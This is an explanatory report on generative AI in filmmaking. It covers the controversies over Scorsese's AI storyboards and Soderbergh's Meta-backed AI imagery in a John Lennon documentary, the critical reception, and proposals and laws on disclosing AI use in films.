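In a promotional video, Scorsese works on images for what Dark Horizons' *Art Directors Are Not Happy With Scorsese* describes as a snow-bound period film. "The idea would be to make a film in your private room," he said, and then pass it on to a crew of 50 or 100 people. Reality Tea reported that he had used FLUX for his new movie, but TheWrap's *Martin Scorsese Slammed by Art Directors Guild for AI Support* (2026) says it is unclear whether he used it to prepare his next film, "What Happens at Night". Citing The New York Times, TheWrap also reports that an investment firm co-founded by Scorsese's manager had introduced him to the company.

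The Art Directors Guild, the union for American storyboard artists, illustrators and set designers, accused Scorsese of "a betrayal of the collaborative nature of cinema". It said he was using a program to do work that belongs to the guild's members, and so bypassing their ideas. It also said developers can build such a program only by taking in huge amounts of copyrighted work, "likely" without consent or payment.

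Individual artists were angrier. Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who has worked for Marvel, said that Scorsese was throwing every storyboard artist he had ever worked with "under the bus", and that the models had probably learned from those artists' drawings. Boots Riley, the director of "Sorry to Bother You", guessed, without evidence, that the company had paid Scorsese's family a great deal of money. The A.V. Club's *Boots Riley, other artists light up Scorsese for his new AI deal* reports that Riley also posted his own stick-figure storyboards and said that they were enough to show people the shots. He later paid an artist to draw a more polished set.

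Judged by its purpose, this use of AI is about as assistive as any. No generated picture reaches the screen, no actor's performance changes, and the director remains in charge. If Scorsese does draw his own storyboards, the program mainly replaces his own drawing on those scenes. But FLUX is fully generative and makes a whole picture from a description. Jackson's condition about likenesses doesn't settle the dispute either, because the people who object aren't the ones depicted. They want a say over their jobs and the use of their drawings.

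The complaint about training is plausible but unproven. Some of the founders of Black Forest Labs earlier helped create Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a vast collection of pictures from the web. Ortiz is one of the artists suing over Stable Diffusion. Black Forest Labs has not published a list of what FLUX was trained on. If the company used storyboards without permission, calling the use of AI assistive does not address the artists' complaint.

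Riley's stick figures show why the complaint about bypassing people is stronger than it first looks. A stick figure in a doorway shows the crew where the actor stands and leaves the design of the door to the production designer. An image generator has to fill in the door, the street, the coats and the light, so the designer receives a finished-looking picture that the director has already approved. Scorsese wants his colleagues to build on these images, and they may feel free to with a director of his experience, but on many films they will probably copy what they see. A rough sketch, or an early conversation with a storyboard artist, leaves more room for someone to have a better idea.

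Citing the gossip column Page Six, Piwoński (2026) reports in *Martin Scorsese pod ostrzałem po słowach o AI* that Scorsese's representatives arranged a private call with Dina Lipton, the guild's president, and told her that he had not meant to belittle the work of film crews. By early July the talks had stalled, and a planned second meeting had not taken place.

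## Steven Soderbergh's use of Meta's AI in the John Lennon documentary

Soderbergh used tools and money from Meta to generate images that fill just under ten minutes of "John Lennon: The Last Interview". Scorsese, by contrast, generated storyboards that audiences will probably never see.

### The interview and the tape

On 8 December 1980, Laurie Kaye, Dave Sholin and Ron Hummel of the San Francisco radio station KFRC interviewed Lennon and Yoko Ono at the Dakota, the couple's New York apartment building. Bert Keane, a record company executive, came with them. Lennon and Ono were promoting "Double Fantasy", their first album in five years, and gave no other radio interview for it. The record company had told the crew not to ask about the Beatles, but Lennon brought the band up himself. He also talked about fatherhood, disco and the period in the 1970s when Ono had thrown him out.

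Mark David Chapman shot Lennon dead a few hours later. He had pestered Kaye outside the building. Soderbergh said in NME's *Steven Soderbergh wants to give you one last moment with John Lennon* (2026) that Kaye thought of warning the security staff but did not, and that she has never forgiven herself.

The film can't include the whole interview, although the festival's synopsis promises "the complete interview for the first time". The tape runs for about 165 minutes and the film for only 97, some of which is new interviews with the three radio reporters. It is also unclear how much of the conversation is new. NME says that most of it has never been heard, but The Film Verdict (2026) says that a full three-hour version is on social media. The Film Verdict's reviewer wrongly dates the interview to January 1980, but the claim about the full version is too specific to dismiss. If it is right,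 people can already hear the conversation without the AI images.

### The deal with Meta

Soderbergh first arranged the conversation into chapters. Where Lennon and Ono talked about a particular person, song or event, he laid archive pictures over their voices. He used more than 1,000 photographs and clips in all, along with 64 pieces of music. The passages where the couple turned philosophical still had no pictures.

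Soderbergh told the trade site Deadline that he began trying out AI images to fill gaps in the documentary as money was running out. Meta then told him it needed a filmmaker to "stress test" tools it was developing, he said, and offered to supply the technology and finish the film if he agreed. The Independent's *John Lennon documentary director Steven Soderbergh defends using AI-generated scenes in film* (2026) quotes this account. According to NME, Meta had not yet released the tools. The Next Web's *Soderbergh used Meta's AI in his Lennon documentary* reports that the company provided funding as well as software, though the amount is not public.

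By this account, Soderbergh turned to AI before Meta made its offer. The shortage of money explains why he accepted Meta's help, but it does not fully explain why he was already experimenting with AI. In April he had given Variety another reason, which sounds more like curiosity than need. He said he was only scared of things he didn't understand and so "felt obligated to engage with it", as Kotaku's *Steven Soderbergh Says He Felt Obligated To Use AI* reported.

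Soderbergh told the Associated Press that he had asked the people he was working with for circles of light, and for a black rose that would become "a Busby Berkeley thing" before it turned into a red one. (Berkeley was the Hollywood choreographer who arranged dancers in kaleidoscopic patterns.) TheWrap reports that the team then adjusted the results to his specifications. In April, Salon (2026) quoted him as saying that such programs require "very close human supervision" and that "you need a Ph.D. in literature to tell it what to do". He clearly did more than type a sentence and accept the first result. The data Meta used to train these tools is unknown.

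### What the images show

Soderbergh calls the style "thematic surrealism". Some images are nearly abstract, such as flowers and patches of light that turn into one another. In a split-screen sequence, lovers caress on one side while paint colours mix on the other. Other images illustrate a remark quite directly. Babies in 1960s clothes cry while Lennon complains about what became of the counterculture, muscular cavemen flex and wink while the couple discuss his macho years, and Napoleon appears when somebody mentions him. Towards the end, people walk on water and float through the sky.

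None of the sequences imitates Lennon or Ono. Soderbergh complained that when people heard about the project, they assumed he would "try and bring John Lennon back to life", as Simpson reports in *I asked Sean and he said, 'Oh, he would've wanted to engage'*. Soderbergh distinguishes between AI images meant to be mistaken for reality and images that are obviously AI, and says that all of his are obvious. The Telegraph's critic thanked God that he had not resurrected Lennon, but Peter Bradshaw wrote in The Guardian that an AI Lennon and Ono, however controversial, would have been more interesting than the images Soderbergh used.

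The film may also use AI outside the abstract passages. The A.V. Club's *Ruin a Beatles documentary with AI?* (2026) describes an AI version of a real event, Lennon's first visit to Ono's exhibition in London, where he climbed a ladder and read the word "Yes" through a spyglass. According to the review, the sequence stretches out archive photographs and fills the screen with swimming letters. But the reviewer may have mistaken ordinary digital effects for AI. The credits also list a conventional graphics company, BigStar Motion Design, and many photographs in the film have added colour washes and flashes of light.

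### The part played by Lennon's family

Accounts differ on how Soderbergh came to the project. The Playlist's *'John Lennon, The Last Interview' Review* (2026) says that Ono and her son, Sean Ono Lennon, approached him. NME says that the producer Nancy Saslow brought him in after persuading Kaye and her colleagues to grant her the rights. NME's version is more likely, since its writer had interviewed Soderbergh, who said that the radio crew had held onto the tape for 45 years and that he didn't think Sean had ever heard it.

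Ono, who is 93, and Sean opened their archive to the film and asked for no creative input. Sean watched it with Soderbergh in New York and "seemed very pleased", Soderbergh told NME. At the premiere, Frémaux read a letter from Sean. Megan Hilborne, who reviewed the film for the website The People's Movies, remembered the letter as a tribute to a beautiful film. The A.V. Club's reviewer also noted that Sean admitted that making a feature out of one interview was a bold idea with plenty of pitfalls.

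Soderbergh asked Sean Lennon what his father would have thought of AI. Sean replied that his father loved new technology and "would've wanted to engage". Soderbergh conceded, however, that nobody will ever know how John Lennon would have felt about it in the end. The A.V. Club's *Steven Soderbergh thinks John Lennon would have liked AI* objected that Sean was five when his father died.

Lennon's career is better evidence of how he would have viewed AI than a small child's memory. An engineer at the Beatles' studio invented artificial double tracking, which makes one vocal take sound like two, largely because Lennon hated having to sing everything twice, so he did like machines that saved him effort. But double tracking and the software that separated his voice from an old demo for the Beatles' 2023 single "Now and Then" both altered something he had already performed, which makes them closer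 to assistive AI. This history suggests that he would have tried an AI generator, but not that he would have wanted its pictures in a film about him.

The family's cooperation settles the question of consent for Lennon's words, music and photographs. It also meets the one condition for using AI set by Peter Jackson, who attended the premiere: respect for the rights of the person on screen. But the family's consent has no bearing on the illustrators and animators who might otherwise have made the images.

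### What the critics thought

The Associated Press wrote that critics at Cannes had "overwhelmingly slammed" the AI sequences. Opinions of the film as a whole were much more mixed. Metacritic, a site that averages critics' ratings, gave it 53 out of 100 on the basis of 11 reviews. By June, 56% of the 18 reviews collected by Rotten Tomatoes were favourable. The main reviews, roughly from the most tolerant of the AI to the most hostile, were these:

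- Owen Gleiberman, in Variety, praised the "dreamy archival collage" and thought the AI did not matter. If Soderbergh had made the fantasy images with older technology, he wrote, "no one would care, and no one should care now". (The Next Web's report that Variety considered them the weakest part of the film is hard to square with this.)
- The Playlist gave the film an A-. Its reviewer thought that any AI in a documentary deserves scepticism, but found these passages brief and said that they "certainly do not poison the movie".
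- TheWrap's reviewer found Lennon's conversation thrilling at times and wrote that the AI contributes to the film's style. The review also raised the threat to jobs.
- Luke Hicks, in The Film Stage, called the criticism of the AI "both accurate and overwrought". Some images worked quite nicely, he thought, but the cavemen "couldn't be in poorer taste".
- Anna Smith, in Rolling Stone UK, gave the film three stars out of five. She found it powerful and the AI sequences out of place.
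- The Film Verdict's reviewer considered the film well made but unsurprising, and the AI "jarringly superfluous and gaudy".
- Jonathan Romney, in Screen Daily (2026), was moved by the couple's words but complained of "egregious AI-created visual ugliness".
- Peter Bradshaw, in The Guardian, compared the images to knock-offs of album covers by Hipgnosis, the design studio that worked for Pink Floyd. He also noticed that Ono warns on the tape that computers may finally replace people, and could not tell whether Soderbergh intended the irony.
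- Vikram Murthi, in IndieWire, gave the film a C. He compared the AI images to the "slop" that gullible older people share on Facebook, although he accepted that Soderbergh had put more thought into them, according to Rotten Tomatoes.
- The A.V. Club's reviewer thought the film was already awful and that the AI made it worse.

These critics knew beforehand that Soderbergh had used AI, and some may have gone in ready to dislike it. But several preferred some AI sequences to others, so they were probably not reacting only to the AI label. Hicks was happy enough with the flowers, and Romney thought the best images looked like expensive versions of old record sleeves.

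Much of the criticism concerns Soderbergh's ideas more than Meta's software. A hand-drawn Napoleon would illustrate the word "Napoleon" just as clumsily, and a real actor winking in a leopard-print tunic could have been just as bad. Gleiberman is right to that extent, but the tool may have encouraged such literal images, because the simplest prompt for a remark about Napoleon contains the word "Napoleon". The A.V. Club's reviewer felt able to guess the prompts from the pictures. An illustrator given the same request might have suggested a better idea, and the artists who criticised Scorsese also feared losing that kind of contribution.

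### Whether AI was necessary

Soderbergh told the Associated Press that his rule for using AI is "It has to be necessary." He asks whether it is the only way to get what he wants to see, and whether it is the best way. He expects many filmmakers to fail "those two challenges".

A director who must show that AI is both the only way and the best way to get an image can use it only when nothing else would work, because the only way is automatically the best. If showing either is enough, the director can use AI whenever it is better than the alternatives. The Lennon film does not meet the stricter requirement to show both.

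Other filmmakers have illustrated tapes like this one without AI. In 1969 a 14-year-old Canadian fan, Jerry Levitan, got into Lennon's hotel room in Toronto and recorded an interview about peace and politics. Josh Raskin turned five minutes of it into "I Met the Walrus" (2007), in which pen drawings illustrate Lennon's words almost as fast as he speaks them. It received an Academy Award nomination. Brett Morgen used animation with Kurt Cobain's private recordings in "Cobain: Montage of Heck" (2015). The A.V. Club points out that the Beatles themselves found ways to illustrate abstract ideas some fifty years ago.

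Soderbergh's own film is further evidence that images like its AI-generated ones can be made without AI. The Playlist's reviewer, who was sympathetic to the film, says that some passages are animated and others AI-generated, and that they are largely indistinguishable apart from two examples.

Soderbergh's strongest argument that he needed AI is the crying babies. "You can't shoot that," he told Deadline, adding that footage of real one-year-olds in tie-dye crying their eyes out would not have been funny. He is right about real babies, but effects artists made computer-generated babies roller-skate in a 2009 commercial for Evian water, and a cartoonist could have drawn the joke for much less money. AI was necessary only if the babies had to look almost real and the film could not afford conventional effects.

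The looser version of Soderbergh's case depends on time and money. He told NME that "there was no other tool that could have gotten us there" in the time available and, according to TheWrap, also said that conventional effects would have cost too much. Both claims are plausible, because a small team of animators could easily need months to make ten minutes of elaborate images, and he was already short of funds.

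However, the filmmakers had partly set the time limit themselves. Beatles Radio's *Steven Soderbergh Shopping Documentary On Final Interview Of John Lennon* (2025) reported that the film was already in production in April 2025 and was planned for completion by the end of that year. It still had no distributor when it reached Cannes, so it had no release date to meet. Soderbergh could have waited and looked for more money, although he would probably have missed the festival and might never have found any.

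Meta's offer complicates the money argument. Soderbergh needed money, and Meta offered to finish his film on condition that he use its AI tools. He was not paying for the work himself and choosing a cheap generator over an expensive team of animators. If a foundation had offered the same support on condition that he hire illustrators, illustration would have looked just as necessary. No such offer is known, so he may have had no better choice.

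Another weakness of his test is that it takes the director's choice of image for granted, so it can only rule out using AI to make a winking caveman, not putting one in the film. A director could also have left these passages without new images. In "Blue" (1993), Derek Jarman, who was losing his sight, kept a single shade of blue on the screen for 79 minutes while voices and music played. Soderbergh did not have to go that far. He had more than 1,000 archive items, which Hilborne thought would have been more than enough to carry the film. IndieWire's review suggested dropping the pictures, since the interview would work "immeasurably better as a stand-alone audio program".

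Soderbergh told the Associated Press that he would have failed at his job without pictures that kept up with the couple's flights of thought. This is a reasonable ambition, because an audience looking at a still photograph through several minutes of philosophy may stop listening. But many critics found that the AI images, which were supposed to hold their attention, distracted them from what Lennon and Ono were saying. A better test would include whether showing an image improves the film more than leaving it out, and judging by the reviews, most of the AI sequences would fail it.

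### What Meta got from the deal

The credits list Meta as the film's "technology partner". Hilborne wrote that the creative direction made a little more sense to her when she saw Meta's name at the end. The A.V. Club called the film "an AI sales pitch in the guise of a documentary".

The A.V. Club overstated its case. It described Meta as the film's producer, but the production companies are Mishpookah Entertainment Group and Sugar23. It also said the obvious explanation for the film was that Meta had paid Soderbergh "a ton of money". Meta helped pay to complete the film, but there is no evidence that he received a large fee. The reviewer wondered whether Soderbergh stayed in his seat during the introduction out of embarrassment, while Hilborne attributed this to shyness.

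A narrower objection still holds, which is that Meta got an Oscar-winning director to demonstrate unreleased products at Cannes in the same month that it became a sponsor of the festival. The arrangement also went further than ordinary product placement, because Meta's product was a tool for making the film. A carmaker that pays to have its car in a chase usually has no stake in how the director makes the rest of the film. Soderbergh had promised to use Meta's product before he could know whether the results would be good, which left him badly placed to judge afterwards whether AI was the best method.

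In Soderbergh's favour, nothing suggests that Meta chose the images or controlled what Lennon and Ono say in the film, and he was open about the company's involvement. The film did not succeed as advertising for Meta, since the reviews associated the company's tools with clip art and slop.

### The precedent and Soderbergh's replies

The A.V. Club's most serious complaint extends beyond this film. Its reviewer sees in it a way of working that "erases an army of collaborators" and replaces them with something close to instant creation. When a respected director works this way, it is easier for others to do the same, and TheWrap's reviewer thought Soderbergh's reputation might earn him the benefit of the doubt. Other well-known directors have since defended AI, including David Fincher, who in November defended his own use of it in "Cliff Booth", as The Playlist's *David Fincher Says A.I. Isn't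 "Hurting Cinema"* (2026) reported. There is no evidence that Soderbergh influenced him.

Soderbergh said somebody has to take the risk. "How do you know where the line is until somebody crosses it?" he asked the Associated Press. He did not think he had crossed it, and said he did not yet know where his own line was. He wanted a filmmaker with some creative credibility to go "full-metal AI" so that everyone could see how people react.

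This makes sense if the line is a matter of taste, since nobody could have predicted how viewers would respond to ten minutes of generated images in a Lennon documentary, and now there is some evidence. It makes less sense if the line is moral. People did not need to see a studio clone an actor's voice without permission to decide it was wrong. An illustrator who objects to the training data would say that Meta crossed the line by using it, before Soderbergh wrote a prompt.

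His wish for a full-AI film also conflicts with his rule, because such a film would almost certainly contain many shots that a camera could have captured better. He called the experiment "necessary", by which he meant necessary for finding out what audiences will accept. Aronofsky's series about the American Revolution had already come close to that experiment, and it was also poorly received.

Soderbergh told the Associated Press that AI cannot do "most jobs that matter" on a film and never will. He expects each department, from costume design to sound editing, to have a different relationship with the technology, and he does not believe that one set of rules can suit them all. That view of the rules is sensible, and the unions' separate contracts for writers and actors support it. His claim about jobs depends on which ones he thinks matter. If he means directing, acting and writing, he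 may be right for a long time, but the people most at risk do other work, and an animator who might have drawn the black rose would presumably consider that work important too.

It is hard to say whether AI took work from anyone on this film. Soderbergh could not afford an animator for these scenes without more funding, so he did not dismiss one to use Meta's tools. But producers can see from the film that they can fill ten minutes of screen time without hiring many artists, and those who can afford artists may do the same. The word "never" is also much too strong, because Soderbergh had used one company's unfinished tools on a tenth of one film, and he cannot know from that what AI will be unable to do in twenty years.

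He predicts that once anybody can reach a certain standard of technical perfection, "imperfection becomes more valuable and more interesting". The reasoning is that smooth, detailed pictures used to be scarce enough to be evidence of skill or money, and they will be evidence of neither if a program can make one in a minute. Something similar happened to painting after cameras could record a face accurately and cheaply. Within a few decades, some of the most admired painters were leaving their brushstrokes visible.

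Critics liked the Lennon film's rambling tape and family snapshots, but complained about the gleaming cities and waxy faces that Meta's tools had produced. Their response supports Soderbergh's argument that this kind of image is losing its value, but it also reflects badly on his film, which includes ten minutes of such images.

One problem with the prediction is that generators can imitate scratched film, shaky cameras and wobbly lines, so imperfection will not stay scarce for long. If audiences keep paying more for imperfections, it will probably be because they believe a person left them there, and they need some reason to trust what the filmmaker tells them.

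### A film without a distributor

The film went on sale at Cannes. The sales company 193, which Patrick Wachsberger founded with backing from the studio Legendary, offered it to international buyers as the company's first premium documentary, according to Beatles Radio's *Steven Soderbergh's John Lennon Movie Gets Major Update After Title Reveal* (2026). The talent agency CAA handled American sales. As of early December 2026, no distributor has announced plans to release the film, and there is no sign that Soderbergh has replaced or shortened the AI sequences.

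The producers had been looking for a distributor since April 2025, a year before Soderbergh's use of AI became news, so the AI alone probably does not explain their difficulty in finding one. The market for Lennon documentaries is also crowded. Screen Daily's review mentions two others from 2024 and 2025, along with a recent film about Paul McCartney. The hostile reviews probably made the search harder, and a distributor might reasonably worry that Beatles fans would stay away. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these factors mattered.

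Rotten Tomatoes had no audience ratings for the film in June. Nearly everything known about how people respond to it comes from critics and festivalgoers, who see far more films than most people and had spent the week arguing about AI. Lennon's fans might be angrier than the critics about the images, or they might hardly notice them while listening to him talk about his son.

### Soderbergh's next use of AI

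The reaction to the Lennon film is unlikely to discourage Soderbergh, because he had already announced a larger use of AI before Cannes. He wants to make a drama about the Spanish-American War of 1898 with the Brazilian actor Wagner Moura. Bang Premier's *Steven Soderbergh planning to use 'a lot of AI'* reported that when Filmmaker Magazine asked how he would recreate the ships, he answered, "A lot of AI." Particle News' *Soderbergh Details AI Plans for Lennon-Ono Doc and Spanish-American War Film* reported that in April he was still working on the casting and budget, and that two studios were interested.

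His reason is again cost. The story calls for sea battles with scores of warships, and "I can't afford that", he told Deadline. GMX's *Steven Soderbergh believes AI will make his war film 'better'* reports that he can build a deck for the actors. He does not think AI can replace their performances. AI is not the only way to show a fleet, since effects companies have been building digital ships for decades, including those in "Titanic" in 1997. It will pass his test only if he counts the cheapest acceptable method as the best one.

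Part of Soderbergh's defence of the Lennon documentary does not apply to his war film. He said the documentary's images were acceptable because they were obviously AI, and nobody could mistake a winking caveman for a record of 1980. The warships, however, will have to look real for the battles to work. He can still say that audiences expect effects in a historical drama and are not being deceived. That is Jackson's argument, and it would apply equally to a film in which AI generated every ship, sailor and wave.

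## Whether filmmakers should tell audiences they used AI

### Two proposals from Cannes

Soderbergh announced his use of AI weeks before the Lennon film screened at Cannes. When the Associated Press asked why he had been so open, he replied, "I'm like my own whistle blower." In the full interview, *Steven Soderbergh used AI in a documentary about John Lennon*, he also said he owed people "total transparency about how I'm doing it".

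Soderbergh complained about people who use AI to manipulate others and keep quiet about it, but he was talking about the world "outside of the creative context", so he was not accusing other directors. The Next Web went further than his words when it concluded that he considers other people's hidden use of AI the real problem. He told journalists roughly how much of his own film was AI, but apparently did not mark the images on the screen.

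On the eve of the festival, Frémaux imagined a label for films that do not use AI, like the one on organic wine, with words such as "This film was made without artificial intelligence". McTaggart (2026), in *Films will need AI labels, warns Cannes boss*, described this as a "warning label", but a warning would go on films that use AI.

Under Frémaux's proposal, directors who avoid AI would have to prove it, while those who use it would not have to disclose it. Organic winemakers similarly have to pay for inspections and paperwork that neighbours who spray their vines don't need.

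### The "No AI Used" label

The Mise en Scène Company (MSC), a London firm that sells film rights to distributors, was already using a label of this kind. In February 2026, during Berlin's film market, it advertised "Forelock" and "Billy Knight", a drama with Al Pacino, on two billboards reading "No AI Used". MSC (2026) presented this as the first time any sales company, distributor or studio had publicly certified that nobody used AI at any stage of a film. The American studio A24 had already made a narrower claim, which is easier to meet, in the credits of its 2024 horror film "Heretic", stating that the makers used no generative AI.

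Paul Yates, MSC's chief executive, told McTaggart that a film made by human hands is "a different kind of asset", just as a painting differs from a print. Yates has films to sell, and MSC's *Human Provenance in Film* suggests that streaming services might charge more for films made without AI.

At Cannes the company turned its label into a wider initiative, also called Human Provenance in Film, which it launched on 13 May, according to Human Provenance in Film's *The conversation*. Its draft standard, Human Provenance in Film's *AI Disclosure Taxonomy* (2026), has three categories:

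- **No AI Used:** nobody used AI in development, production or post-production.
- **Assistive AI:** AI improved something that people had made, and replaced nobody's role.
- **Generative AI:** AI did creative or production work that a person would otherwise have done.

The definition of "No AI Used" has already changed. In the spring it also covered marketing and ownership documents, and MSC counted spell-checking as assistive AI, so a producer could have lost the label because a lawyer used an AI spelling checker on a contract. The draft drops both. Consultation on it closed on 31 October, and no final version had appeared by early December.

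### One film, several statements

Suppose the makers of a drama use AI to remove hum from the soundtrack, clone the lead actress's voice for the English dub, and generate ten minutes of dream scenes in which people fly.

Filmmakers could state that they used AI, but the same statement would be true if they had used it only to remove background hum from the sound. Viewers would learn very little from this notice, especially if most other films carried it too.

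Filmmakers could instead state where they used AI and how much. For example, they could note in the credits that software generated ten minutes of dream scenes and, with the actress's consent, her English voice. A viewer who dislikes cloned voices could then choose the subtitled version. If the credits also named the generator, people who object to how its developer obtained training data could take that into account. The draft standard does not cover training data.

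The makers could not certify that they used no AI, even if they cut the dream scenes and dropped the dub, because the draft counts noise reduction as assistive AI. A director who painted every frame by hand would also lose the "No AI Used" label if they used noise reduction to remove a hum from the soundtrack.

Under the draft, the whole film counts as "Generative AI" because a production takes the highest category that applies to any part of it. A single generated background would put it in the same category. The producer can list the tools and scenes on a form, but only buyers see those details. Audiences see the category at most, and nobody has to show them even that, according to Human Provenance in Film's *Questions about the standard*. This is convenient for film buyers and sellers, but it hides the information most useful to viewers.

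The draft would probably also classify Flawless's dubbing software as generative, though Scott Mann sells it as assistive AI. Under the draft, any function that exists only because of AI is generative, and hardly anyone redrew actors' mouths for dubbing before such software existed.

### What happens when people know

Filmmakers have good reason to worry about AI labels. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with a total of 27,491 participants. In one, according to the study's *Online Appendix*, people read poems by ChatGPT about impermanence, regret or memory. The researchers varied what participants believed about the author, and participants rated a text lower when they believed AI had written it or helped to write it.

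The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works. Novamag's *The authenticity penalty* reports that the effect was negative and statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments, with a standardised size of 0.24. This is a small effect. If one person rated a text with a human label and another rated it with an AI label, the first would give the higher rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. But none of the researchers' attempts to reduce the penalty worked.

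Raj pointed out in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that the experiments show nothing about the quality of AI writing, because the texts stayed the same. The experiments also used short pieces of writing, whereas a film is the work of many people. Viewers might forgive ten AI-generated minutes in a film, or they might think less of the other ninety because of them.

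A similar drop is what a label is meant to cause when an AI-generated picture appears to show a real event. *Labeling AI-generated media online* describes two experiments with social media posts that contained AI-generated images. People who saw a label believed the posts' claims less than people who didn't, by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. They also found the images less credible, by 0.34 standard deviations. Documentary makers are in an awkward position because they want viewers to admire their images as art and also to trust them as evidence.

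Participants rated identical creative texts lower when they were labeled as AI-written, largely because the texts seemed less authentic. Authenticity can be reasonable to care about, so the penalty isn't necessarily mere prejudice. A reader may enjoy a poem about regret partly because they believe the poet felt it. If so, labeling an AI-written poem corrects a false belief that contributed to the enjoyment, and a filmmaker who hides the use of AI benefits from the same kind of belief.

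This argument supports disclosing a generated performance much better than it supports disclosing noise reduction, since nobody admires a soundtrack because a person removed the hum. Few people thought filmmakers owed them a notice about invisible digital effects either. Disclosure matters most where viewers would otherwise mistake an image for a record of something that happened, or credit a person with work that AI did.

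### Why the honest may lose

The experiments imply that disclosing the use of AI is fairly certain to lower a film's ratings slightly, while hiding it lowers them only if somebody finds out. If disclosure lowers ratings by 6% and exposure would lower them by 25% (a figure chosen only for illustration), a filmmaker who cares only about ratings does better to keep quiet unless the chance of exposure is above 24%.

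Filmmakers who don't disclose their use of AI may even gain credibility when others do. When only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even after researchers explain how the labelling works. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises that research, along with an experiment on Airbnb hosts' profiles. People had written all of the profiles. Participants trusted the supposedly AI-written ones less, but only if they thought they were looking at a mixture of human and AI writing. Film audiences now expect such a mixture, so this may be a particularly bad time to be the filmmaker who admits using AI.

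Mann told TheWrap that many people are reluctant to admit they use AI tools and that "everyone is using" the assistive kind. He offered no figures, and he sells assistive AI, so he benefits if filmmakers think their competitors already use it. He also said that "people don't know how to talk about it", which is a more innocent explanation than fear of punishment. A sound editor, for example, may not think of a noise filter as AI.

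Advertisers seem more willing than filmmakers to disclose that they used AI. About 40% of entries at this year's Cannes Lions, a separate festival for advertising, disclosed AI use, double the proportion of the year before, according to Raz in *Cannes proved AI needs filmmakers more than filmmakers need AI*. The festival had added an award category for work that combines AI with human craft, which gave some entrants a reason to disclose. The increase could reflect wider use of AI, greater honesty or both.

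Compulsory labels could affect the work itself. Rhein-Main-Universitäten's *When Transparency Changes Creativity* reports that, in experiments with an image generator, participants who expected ordinary viewers to learn about the AI put less of their own creativity into the pictures. This is a reason to prefer detailed disclosure. If a film gets the same label for one generated background as for a hundred, a director who has already used one has less reason to avoid using more.

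In theory, audiences could reverse the incentive by assuming that every film without a label used AI heavily. Filmmakers who had used no AI would label their work to avoid suspicion, those who had used a little would say how little, and a missing label would then suggest heavy use. Economists call this unravelling. It works only if audiences can trust the labels, since a dishonest producer can also print "No AI Used" on a poster.

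### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required some disclosure since 2 August 2026. A regulation passed in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change Article 50's date (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026).

Article 50 places separate duties on the companies that supply AI generators and the people who use them professionally. Suppliers must mark the output in a way that software can read. The extension for suppliers whose systems were already on the market ended on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Professional users, including film producers, must tell the public when they show a deepfake. They had no extension, according to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*. The machine-readable mark does not fulfil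 their duty because cinema audiences cannot see it.

The law defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would wrongly seem authentic. In guidelines from 20 July, the European Commission (2026) said it expects film audiences to be misled by AI-generated actors, replicas of real ones, de-aging, and false images of people or events in documentaries, but not by ordinary special effects or generated backgrounds.

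Human Provenance in Film asks whether AI replaced somebody's work, while the Commission asks whether it would deceive the audience. The two can reach opposite answers:

| Use of AI | Draft industry standard | Article 50, on the Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hum from the soundtrack | Assistive | No disclosure |
| Cloning an actress's voice for a dub | Generative | Disclosure probably required |
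| Dream scenes with flying people | Generative | No disclosure |
| A generated ancient city behind real actors | Generative | No disclosure |
| Making an actor look slightly younger without changing the performance | Assistive | Disclosure probably required |

The drama with the flying people would therefore need a notice only about the voice. Soderbergh's planned warships would probably not need one if real actors stand in front of them.

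A lighter rule applies to works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional. Their makers must still disclose a deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the display or enjoyment of the work. The makers of the drama would not have to keep a warning on screen whenever the actress spoke. But they would have to inform viewers by the time the deepfake was first encountered, so a line in the end credits would probably come too late. Documentaries qualify for the lighter rule only in some cases, because the Commission holds that when a work is both informative and creative, its informative side prevails.

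Before the guidelines were final, the *Joint Letter To EVP Virkkunen AI Labelling and Transparency Guidelines* (2026) from ACT, which represents Europe's commercial broadcasters, warned of "systemic over-labelling". ACT objected that the draft covered clearly fictional content and judged a film by its most easily misled viewer. The final text exempts unrealistic images and minor edits, but still tells producers to consider children, elderly people and others whom AI might fool more easily. This requirement is sensible for an advertisement on social media but harder to apply to a film for adults, because a producer can always imagine one viewer who mistakes a face made younger with AI for an old recording.

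Disclosure requirements are weaker elsewhere. Britain has no specific rule on labelling AI in films, according to *A clear lens on AI* by the law firm Bird & Bird. The American Academy considered making disclosure compulsory in 2025 but decided against it.

### The question on Berlin's form

For its February 2026 edition, the Berlin Film Festival asked filmmakers on its submission form, "Have you used AI in any way in the making of this?" Tricia Tuttle, the festival's director, told an audience in India that the question was "a piece of research" and that she did not want to make rules at this stage. She was curious about uses such as budgeting and scheduling, and had no plans for on-screen labels, Screen Daily reported.

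After it opened, the festival told AFP that it did not intend to issue statements on AI in the film industry, according to The Star's *AI revolution looms over film industry* (2026). Berlinale's *Film Submission FAQ* for the 2027 edition says that the festival accepts films made with AI and may ask their makers for more information.

Berlin receives about 8,000 submissions a year and chooses 200, so the answers could be far better evidence than Mann's claim about "everyone". But the question's wording, "in any way", is so broad that a producer who used AI to plan a shooting schedule should answer yes, as should one who generated the whole film. Filmmakers are also answering the people who will accept or reject their work, and they can't know whether those people ignore the answer. The festival would get more honest answers if it collected them anonymously or after choosing the films.

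### Who could check a "no AI" claim

Human Provenance in Film has no inspectors to check films the way inspectors can test an organic vineyard's grapes for pesticides. Instead, a producer signs a declaration, and the buyer relies on it as they would on a promise that the music rights are clear. The organisation argues that no technical system can reliably detect AI across all kinds of production, and that audits would cost independent filmmakers too much.

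The signature has some force, because a buyer can hold the producer responsible for a false declaration. But a producer can sign a false declaration without knowing it is false. The organisation warns that AI features in Photoshop, the editing program DaVinci Resolve and most major audio applications may be switched on by default. It therefore advises producers to collect written statements from every contractor, but those statements depend on what the contractors' own staff noticed.

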